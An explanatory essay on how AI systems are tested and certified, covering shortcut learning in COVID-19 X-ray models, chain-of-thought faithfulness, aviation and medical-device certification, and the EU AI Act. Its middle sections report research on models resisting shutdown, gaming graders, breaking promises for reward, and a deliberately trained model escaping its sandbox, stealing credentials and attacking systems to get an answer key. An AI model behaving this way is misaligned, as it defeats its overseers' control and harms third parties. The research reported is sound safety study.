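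DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way those groups did. They took 408 images of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images of people without the disease from a single American hospital. A model could therefore identify the COVID-19 patients perfectly from any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the labels.

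The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts because the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Those models also did well on images from their own collection and poorly on images from the other collection.

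The researchers tested two explanations for the drop other than shortcuts. The first was that complex models might be more prone to this failure, but simpler models also showed a drop. The second was that the two collections might have defined the disease differently. Many of the published images probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish diagnoses came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients' lungs may have looked normal. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

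The researchers then tested one suspected shortcut directly. X-rays carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the sources. Moving a marker typical of the COVID-19 images onto an image of a patient without the disease raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so the markers themselves were influencing the models.

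A developer who blamed the poor results on a lack of variety among patients might have added thousands more images from the same two sources, leaving the shortcut just as useful. Removing the markers would not have been enough either, because the models also used differences in how patients were positioned. Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex in both collections, which would help wherever the disease was more common in one sex. Good results at a second hospital are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

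Later researchers found that the problem depends on how people assemble the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect particular shortcuts. These models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody looked for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that shortcut learning also affects models for other diseases, and that more data does not necessarily prevent it.

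### The limits of heat maps

DeGrave and colleagues first suspected the markers because of saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers used the maps to form hypotheses, which they then tested by altering the images.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested maps that are meant to highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They replaced the values that a trained network had learned with random ones and drew its maps again. With some popular methods the maps hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Other methods passed this check.

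Even an explanation method that passes testing can falsely reassure a doctor. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux whose maps highlighted regions that radiologists also considered important, yet their experiments still showed signs of bias in the data. A map shows where the useful information is, but not what it is. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a model that relied on them could produce a map that looked medically sensible.

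### What models write about their own reasons

A language model's chain of thought may leave out the real cause of its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in about 25 per cent of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent.

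*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found the same gap in two versions of o3 from different points in its training. It tested whether the models try to please their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. The models wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. In at least 7 per cent of transcripts, therefore, they took such an action without writing about the grader.

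Someone who searches transcripts for the word "grader" could also make the opposite mistake and blame the grader for behaviour it did not cause. A model may write about the grader and then act for some other reason. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that written reasoning often does not lead clearly to the final action.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic measured activations inside Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also weakened the internal pattern that represented the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Finding the pattern shows only that the information was present, but the effect of weakening it is evidence that the model was using that information.

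### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some AI models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* said in its headline that models might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade had considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as causes, and thought neither could be the whole explanation.

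Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the models were unsure which instruction came first, because the user had told them both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The researchers rebuilt the test, changed its wording and timing, and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
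| Advance warning that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it faced being wiped, and finishing its maths should not have given it a reason to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 attempts each.

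Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, as failure to comply, even trying to submit answers early or save them. The low figure in the first row therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93 per cent of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect score over 1,000 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. The clearer instructions changed two things at once, because they gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep requesting problems. Some earlier failures had occurred because the model thought it should comply by doing nothing.

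Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording did not always work. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable of the 13 models Palisade tested resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of attempts. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. But Live Science reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade tried its wording both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the general instructions given before a conversation.

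Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than the wording Google DeepMind had written. It did not report results for Grok 4, the model on which clear instructions had been least effective.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a general wish to survive, and agreed that a drive to complete the task explained much of the behaviour. But it did not accept that removing a behaviour by changing the prompt establishes why the behaviour occurred. With enough searching, researchers can find a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour, and perhaps one that produces it. Palisade therefore thinks it matters how hard researchers had to search, and said it had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

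The remaining disagreement is about what a drive to complete tasks implies. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a job is exactly what people should worry about, because shutdown would interfere with almost any job. On this view, clear instructions override the model's reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that a narrow version of this drive was enough to explain the results, in which a model told to do one task infers that shutdown would prevent it. He did not rule out a more general tendency, but no longer considered the test evidence for one.

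The experiments are strong evidence that survival was not the main motive in the models Google DeepMind tested. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models were confused by their instructions or tend to treat restrictions as obstacles, and these causes need different fixes. Clearer instructions would fix confusion, but a model that treats restrictions as obstacles might obey a clear rule about shutdown and still work around a security check, as OpenAI's long-running model did. To distinguish the two causes, researchers could tell models that every restriction takes priority over the task, then introduce restrictions that the instructions do not name. A model that had only been confused should respect them.

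Thorstad, a philosopher, draws a narrower conclusion from the same results. The task involved no serious harm, and once the instructions were clarified, most of the resistance came from one model. He considers this far too little evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. But the three most capable models often resisted before the clarification, so a company that gives unclear instructions still has reason to worry about accidents.

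In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and other researchers at AISI (2025) criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. They compared these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language, and argued that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The criticism applies to striking transcripts from AI tests. One transcript can show that a model did something once, but a tester needs comparison cases to find out why.

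### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment to find out whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects the grader to reward it. These motives are hard to separate, because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

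1. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
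4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

They used training because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test. The measure of how far the grader influences behaviour is:

Gap = *R*(*G*₊, *D*₋) − *R*(*G*₋, *D*₊)

*R* is how often a copy breaks its promise. *G*₊ means the copy has learned that the grader favours finishing the task over honesty, and *D*₋ means it has learned that the developer's leadership favours honesty. In the second term, the copy has learned that the grader favours honesty and the leadership favours finishing the task. A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference more than the leadership's.

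The researchers tested versions of o3 from early and late in its capabilities training, before any safety training. They made about 300 attempts under each condition:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had one belief about the grader, and 13 per cent of the time when it had the opposite belief. A tester who saw only the first result might have called the model honest. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

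For the early version, either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing one copy with the original model would have mixed this effect with the effect of beliefs about the grader, so the design compares two copies, which largely removes the first effect.

An earlier version of the method gave a misleading answer. Højmark and colleagues taught models the preference of only one authority at a time, and tested this on models they had deliberately trained to please a known authority. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning suggested that they were inferring one authority's preference from another's. After reading that EU law favoured a certain style of code, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded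 that the leadership must want it too. The researchers solved this by having the documents describe authorities that disagreed.

The researchers then checked the new method on three models, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for all three. On three other kinds of task, the results slightly favoured the grader over the user, even for the model trained to please users. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which is plausible but also lets them avoid faulting the method. The method also gave larger gaps for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

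Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others. The researchers found that the change could not be adequately explained by later versions having learned the documents better or reasoning for longer. They could not rule out some unnoticed difference in how the documents described each authority. The results apply to o3 before safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved.

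*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, warns that training against misconduct may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. If a developer penalises broken promises, the model may learn that this grader checks promises. It would then pass a retest with the same grader but might still break a promise when it expects nobody to check.

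### A model trained on flawed tasks

Anthropic tested a suspected cause by deliberately creating it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments where they knew a model could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks.

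Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and misbehaving would not earn a reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The prospect of a grade changed its answer to the same request, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a transcript of an attack.

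People could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either kind of test alone. The ordinary alignment tests would be falsely reassuring because, according to Qi and colleagues, they make it very hard to tell that the model is misaligned. Someone who saw only the attacks might conclude that the model was malicious in every setting, or wanted to survive, and would then try to fix the wrong problem.

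Hacker-Opus received more training than the starting version, and that training was flawed, so the difference between the two versions could partly reflect the amount of training. Comparing Hacker-Opus with a model trained for equally long on sound tasks would separate these causes. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents.

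Other evidence about motive supports the same conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, describes the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as trying to trick the evaluation's scorer. In November, Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because cheating increases their score. Evidence of such a motive doesn't show which part of training produced it.

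It is also unclear why Hacker-Opus's misconduct stayed within graded tasks, when the model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment had misbehaved more widely. In that experiment, when the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but no longer misbehaved more widely. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker-Opus may similarly have seen cheating as a way to get through training, and so had no reason to become worse in general.

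The blog also reports two rival theories. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suspects that quick habits, such as a sensational writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to win a reward do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from looser judgements, which it can sway only by flattery. If he is right, a model that hacks automatic graders may mislead human users in subtler ways, and a test that checks only for hacking would miss this.

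### Testing an explanation

Before accepting the repair, the hospital could have tested the vendor's explanation on cases where the patient's age differed but the scanner was the same, such as adults scanned on the portable machine. If infants' small skulls caused the failures, the program should miss about 5 per cent of bleeds in these adults, as it does in other adults. If the scanner caused the failures, the program should miss about 20 per cent.

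Suppose the hospital tries the original program on 20 such scans with known bleeds, and it misses four. The probability of exactly four misses is about 21.8 per cent if the scanner is the cause and 1.3 per cent if age is, so the result is about 16 times as probable under the scanner explanation. The vendor's retest on infants could barely distinguish between the explanations, because training on more infant scans from the same machine should help under either one.

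The hospital should write down each prediction before it runs the test, since people can usually find an explanation for a result they have already seen. After the vendor repairs the program again, the hospital should test it on the portable scanner's images of adults and infants, and then on images from another noisy machine that wasn't used in the repair. If the program fails on the other machine's images, the vendor may have taught it to recognise one scanner's noise without making it better at handling noise in general.

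Such checks are harder for an AI agent that has already caused harm, because outsiders may not have its training records or be able to run the same version. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer that wants to restore the system sooner can limit what the system may do until the repair has worked on cases absent from both the original test and the new training.

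## What a safety certificate assumes

A hospital that cannot run such checks itself may prefer to buy a program that an authorised body has certified as meeting stated requirements. A tester can report that a program found 950 of 1,000 bleeds without judging whether that is enough, so a test result alone is not a certificate. An auditor examines a developer's system, evidence or procedures, and may produce a list of faults instead of an approval. A licence is permission to do something, such as practise medicine or run an airline.

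Official terms do not always match these distinctions. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device, the manufacturer may sell it. Clearance is therefore closer to a licence, though a hospital may read it as a certificate.

The buyer of a certified product does not repeat the assessor's work. That is reasonable if five assumptions hold, and they usually hold much better for a lift than for an AI system:

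| Assumption | In a lift | What strains it in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification says what the product must do | The doors stay shut unless the car is at a floor | Nobody can write down the right answer to every request |
| The product stays fixed | The brakes remain the ones the inspector tested | Developers change models, instructions and tools, sometimes within weeks |
| The tests represent use | The inspector loads the car with more weight than it will carry | Users, inputs and surrounding software differ from those in the test |
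| People know how the product can fail | Cables wear and doors jam | A learned model can fail in ways that nobody has listed |
| The assessor can detect a failure | Anyone can see a car stop between floors | A wrong answer can sound right, and a model may recognise the test |

The scan program fits these assumptions fairly well, while a general-purpose chatbot fits them badly. The scan program has one task, its developer can freeze it, and a radiologist finds out the next morning what it missed.

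Even a clear specification can be the wrong one. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it solves the user's problem. The paper applies the same distinction to data. Verifying the scan program's data might mean checking that doctors labelled every bleed correctly, while validating it would mean asking whether the set should have included infants. An assessor who only verifies can approve a product that meets its specification and still endangers people.

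### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal tail surface. A high reading from either of two sensors could activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again after five seconds.

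An aircraft manufacturer must classify each possible malfunction by severity, and the class determines how strong the evidence of safety must be. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, explains that this class depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

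Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the tail as MCAS would. The pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the tail to move this way. A faulty sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

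On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the other one. The software then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it until the last few times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault struck an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew apparently used the switches that cut off the automatic movement, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. The software moved the tail once more, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

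A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They used the cut-off switches after several activations and landed safely. Someone who had seen only that flight might have thought Boeing's assumptions were sound.

The NTSB concluded from preliminary information that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It did not claim that Boeing's assumptions about those responses alone caused the crashes. MCAS responded to a high sensor reading as its designers intended, so comparing the code with its specification would not have revealed the problem. Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 and had pilots assess it again in a simulator, but its hazard class stayed the same.

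In a 2002 study, the FAA and the industry had already warned that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better ones and require manufacturers to use them. It also asked for a review of other aircraft, because their manufacturers might have made the same assumptions. It also matters who checks the manufacturer, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft covers conflicts of interest and the FAA's practice of delegating its authority.

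### Aviation and learned models

Aircraft software developers have to connect each part of their code to a requirement. Suppose the aircraft must warn its crew if they descend below 500 feet with the wheels up. Engineers turn this into more detailed requirements, such as how often to read the altimeter, and then into code. An inspector can follow the connections from requirements to code to check that the engineers have implemented and tested every requirement. She can also start from the code to find parts that no requirement explains, which might do something nobody intended. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also examine how the software copes with failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data.

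A neural network that recognises runways in camera images breaks these connections. It may contain thousands of weights, which are numbers set during training, and nobody can identify which ones implement the requirement to recognise a runway in rain. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adds that engineers may be unable to identify the model's abnormal behaviour in advance, which undermines the usual practice of listing each way a component could fail and working out the consequences.

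The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, with further tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It wants to start with uses where a failure would do little harm. Every updated model has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often updates can reach aircraft. A model that keeps learning in flight may need active monitoring or repeated certification, and the FAA treats this as a research problem.

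The industry is more optimistic, and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) says current certification will be largely suitable for models that do not change in service. Part of the disagreement is over what "certification" means. The FAA also expects its existing regulations to be adequate for such models, because those regulations require a system to do its job safely without prescribing how. But it considers the detailed guidance on software inadequate, since the instructions for tracing code do not apply to a neural network. Refusing all learned systems would also have drawbacks. The FAA notes that the latest collision-avoidance standard already uses risk models developed through machine learning.

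One way around the problem is to rely less on the model. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) considers run-time assurance, in which another system monitors the model during operation and can limit it or take over. Engineers can certify the monitor by conventional methods if it is simple enough, but it must still detect danger early enough to act. The report, which covers work from 2021 to 2024, also recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

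*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft joint standard that treats a learned model and the processing of its data as a single unit. The developer sets requirements for the unit's performance, data and training instead of tracing every weight. This replaces some of the engineering explanation with statistical evidence, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the test data resemble actual flights.

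The first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It would also stop at design assurance level C, which corresponds to failures classed as "major". European guidance sets the target for such failures at below about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this target would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, compared with 3 billion for catastrophic failures, so the limit keeps the required testing feasible. But Boeing classed MCAS failures as "major". If a manufacturer misjudged a learned system in the same way, the system would fall within the standard's limit.

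The draft standard also leaves out human factors, the part of the assessment that went wrong at Boeing. EUROCAE's AI working group page, *WG-114*, lists a separate report on human factors. Both documents were still drafts in late October 2026. The standard's target date had moved from June to 31 December, after an early ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules than the FAA. It proposed its first AI specifications on 10 November 2025. In a paper for aviation regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely within a declared range of conditions, including abnormal ones. The evidence should grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the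 loop" is not enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic when something goes wrong.

In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* explains that the agency applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to systems that may operate with no person present. The FAA uses papers written for single projects, and its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft aircraft certification policy of any kind on 28 September.

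### Medical devices and planned updates

The FDA clears most AI devices by finding them substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The manufacturer may have to supply performance data, but often does not need to run a patient trial. This saves time and money, and it is reasonable if the older device is good and the new one fails in similar ways. But two equally accurate scan programs may rely on different features of the image, so the older program's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave on an unfamiliar scanner.

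*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

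The 43 per cent is a share of recalls, or about 78 of them. Only 6.3 per cent of the devices had any recall. A recall can also mean a software correction instead of a withdrawal. But the figures leave out faulty devices that nobody investigates. The study also cannot show that clinical validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than nine-tenths of the recalls, perhaps because they hurried products to market, or because more hospitals used those products and noticed faults.

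Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without asking for a new clearance. The scan program's vendor, for instance, might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 94 per cent of bleeds and does no worse than the current version on any group of patients.

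Such a plan suits software better than a rule that treats each update as a new product, because a slow approval can leave a known fault in use for months. But the plan moves much of the judgement from the product to the test that each update must pass. A good plan would require new scans for each update and keep them away from the people doing the retraining, so that the vendor can't pick whichever version scores best on familiar scans. The plan also cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw.

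### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements, which cover areas such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself by checking its own procedures and documents, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

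The mark on a hiring program is not certification in the sense used here, because no authorised body makes the statement behind it. A company that sees the same mark on two programs might wrongly suppose that an outsider had examined them. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must examine some biometric systems unless the provider has followed approved standards. Medical devices that already need a notified body under device law have their AI assessed through the same procedure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act relies mainly on aviation law to bring its requirements into civil aviation. EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to introduce them.

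The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not give a number. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and a provider that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the requirement the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Without the standards, one provider may choose an easy test and declare success, while a more cautious one may withdraw a useful product because it cannot tell how much accuracy would be enough.

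The missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the start date for stand-alone systems has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI embedded in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq, a system already in service by then will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though there is some uncertainty over systems run by public authorities. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements later.

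### What a defensible certificate would state

A certificate is easier to defend if it states its assumptions, so that a buyer can check whether they hold in her own case. One for the hospital's scan program might read as follows:

| Entry | What the certificate could state |
|---|---|
| Use | Ranks adult head scans so that the doctor on call sees likely bleeds first. Not for infants |
| Configuration | Version 4.2 with its standard alert threshold and images from two named scanner models |
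| Human role | A radiologist rereads every scan by the next morning |
| Evidence | Found 950 of 1,000 bleeds at three hospitals that had no part in its development |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent interval of 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. No data on patients who have had brain surgery |
| Expiry | Two years after issue |
| Changes that void it | A new scanner model, an end to the rereading, or any update outside the agreed plan |
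| Monitoring and reporting | Hospitals count missed bleeds every month. The vendor reports serious harm within 15 days |

The certificate states an approved use in place of a complete specification. EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for, and buyers need to know this as much as the approved use. The certificate should also state the human's role, because the 737 MAX was certified on wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. If the certifier assumes that radiologists will catch a program's errors, it should have observed them doing so on an ordinary busy morning, with the program's other alerts switched on.

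The interval of 93.5 to 96.2 per cent accounts only for chance in which scans were chosen. If the program worked much better at one of the three hospitals than at the others, an interval that accounted for this difference would be wider. The interval also doesn't show how well the program would work at a fourth hospital with unusual patients. A certifier should publish the results for each hospital so that a buyer can see how much they vary.

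An expiry date protects against gradual changes that no single event reveals, such as an ageing population or staff who stop checking over time. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk systems. Either period may be reasonable for a program that stays the same, but if the developer replaces the model every few months, the list of changes that void the certificate matters far more than the expiry date.

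Monitoring can catch errors that the original assessment missed, but it takes time. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients with bleeds a year. A program that misses 5 per cent will miss about ten. If the hospital investigates whenever the year's total of missed bleeds reaches 16, it has about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the miss rate doubles to 10 per cent, the hospital has about an 86 per cent chance of noticing, but it may have to wait the whole year. Ten such hospitals that pooled their reports would see 200 bleeds in just over five weeks, which is a strong reason to make reporting a condition of the certificate. Monitoring works only where somebody establishes the right answer afterwards, as the radiologist does each morning.

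This table would be much harder to fill in for a general-purpose chatbot. A certifier could still say something useful about one product built on it, such as a service that answers questions about hospital appointments and passes everything else to a person. The certificate would have to name the model and its instructions, tools and filters. It would not cover a buyer who used the same model to answer medical questions, however well the appointment service had performed.

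### Narrow certificates and broad readings

Critics can object that people will read a certificate this narrow as a general statement that the product is safe. The Swiss label experiment offers some support for this objection, because trust in a diagnostic AI rose even though the label did not cover its accuracy. A patient who sees "certified" on a screen probably won't look up which scanner models the certificate covers.

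The scope may also depend on what is easy to measure. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an example from Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering race, ethnicity and sex. Givens said that when campaigners asked why the law left out disability, they were told that discrimination against disabled people would be too hard to measure. A disabled applicant who hears that a tool has passed its bias audit could easily think the audit covered disability.

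Defenders of certificates reply that buyers will choose a product anyway, and without certificates they will rely mostly on vendors' marketing. A vendor can advertise a scan program as "95 per cent accurate" without mentioning that its makers never tested it on infants. If a certificate states the program's intended use, the hospital at least knows what to ask about next. The certifier can also withdraw the certificate if the vendor breaks its terms.

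The reply is strongest for buyers who have the time and duty to read the certificate's terms. A hospital's purchasing staff can compare them with the hospital's scanners, patients and working hours, and refuse to buy if they do not match. Patients can do little with the same document, so a mark aimed at them may mislead more than it informs. A children's hospital might also reject a program that works well on infants if no certifier has covered that use yet, even when nobody would otherwise look at the scans until morning.

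Certifiers can reduce the danger by requiring vendors to show the approved use and the main exclusions beside the mark. They should also test this wording before adopting it, by showing the certificate to doctors and patients, asking which uses it covers, and counting how many think it applies to infants. A certifier that assumes, without checking, that people will read the exclusions makes the same kind of assumption about human behaviour that Boeing made about pilots.

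## Audits and approval of general-purpose AI models

A certificate for the hospital's scan program can name one use and list the changes that would void the certificate. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a popular chatbot, has many uses, and its developer cannot know in advance what people will ask it.

An assessor who tests a model's most common uses may be wrong to assume that it does about as well on similar ones. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which management consultants who used AI were more productive and did better work on many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. An average over all the tasks could have hidden that failure.

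### The model, the deployment or the developer

An authority that wants to approve general-purpose AI first has to decide what it is approving:

| What the authority approves | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | Errors that depend on the users, tools or setting |
| A deployment | Is the model safe enough for this use, with these people and safeguards? | Misuse elsewhere, and harm before anyone deploys the model |
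| The developer's procedures | Does the company find and control risks in the way it has promised? | Weak procedures that the company follows perfectly |

Approving the model makes sense for dangers that are present wherever it is used, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. It makes less sense for ordinary errors, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe for ranking scans. Approving procedures suits a company that updates its models every few weeks, since the approval can remain valid from one version to the next. But an auditor can truthfully report full compliance even if the company's procedure is only to run a lenient test before each release.

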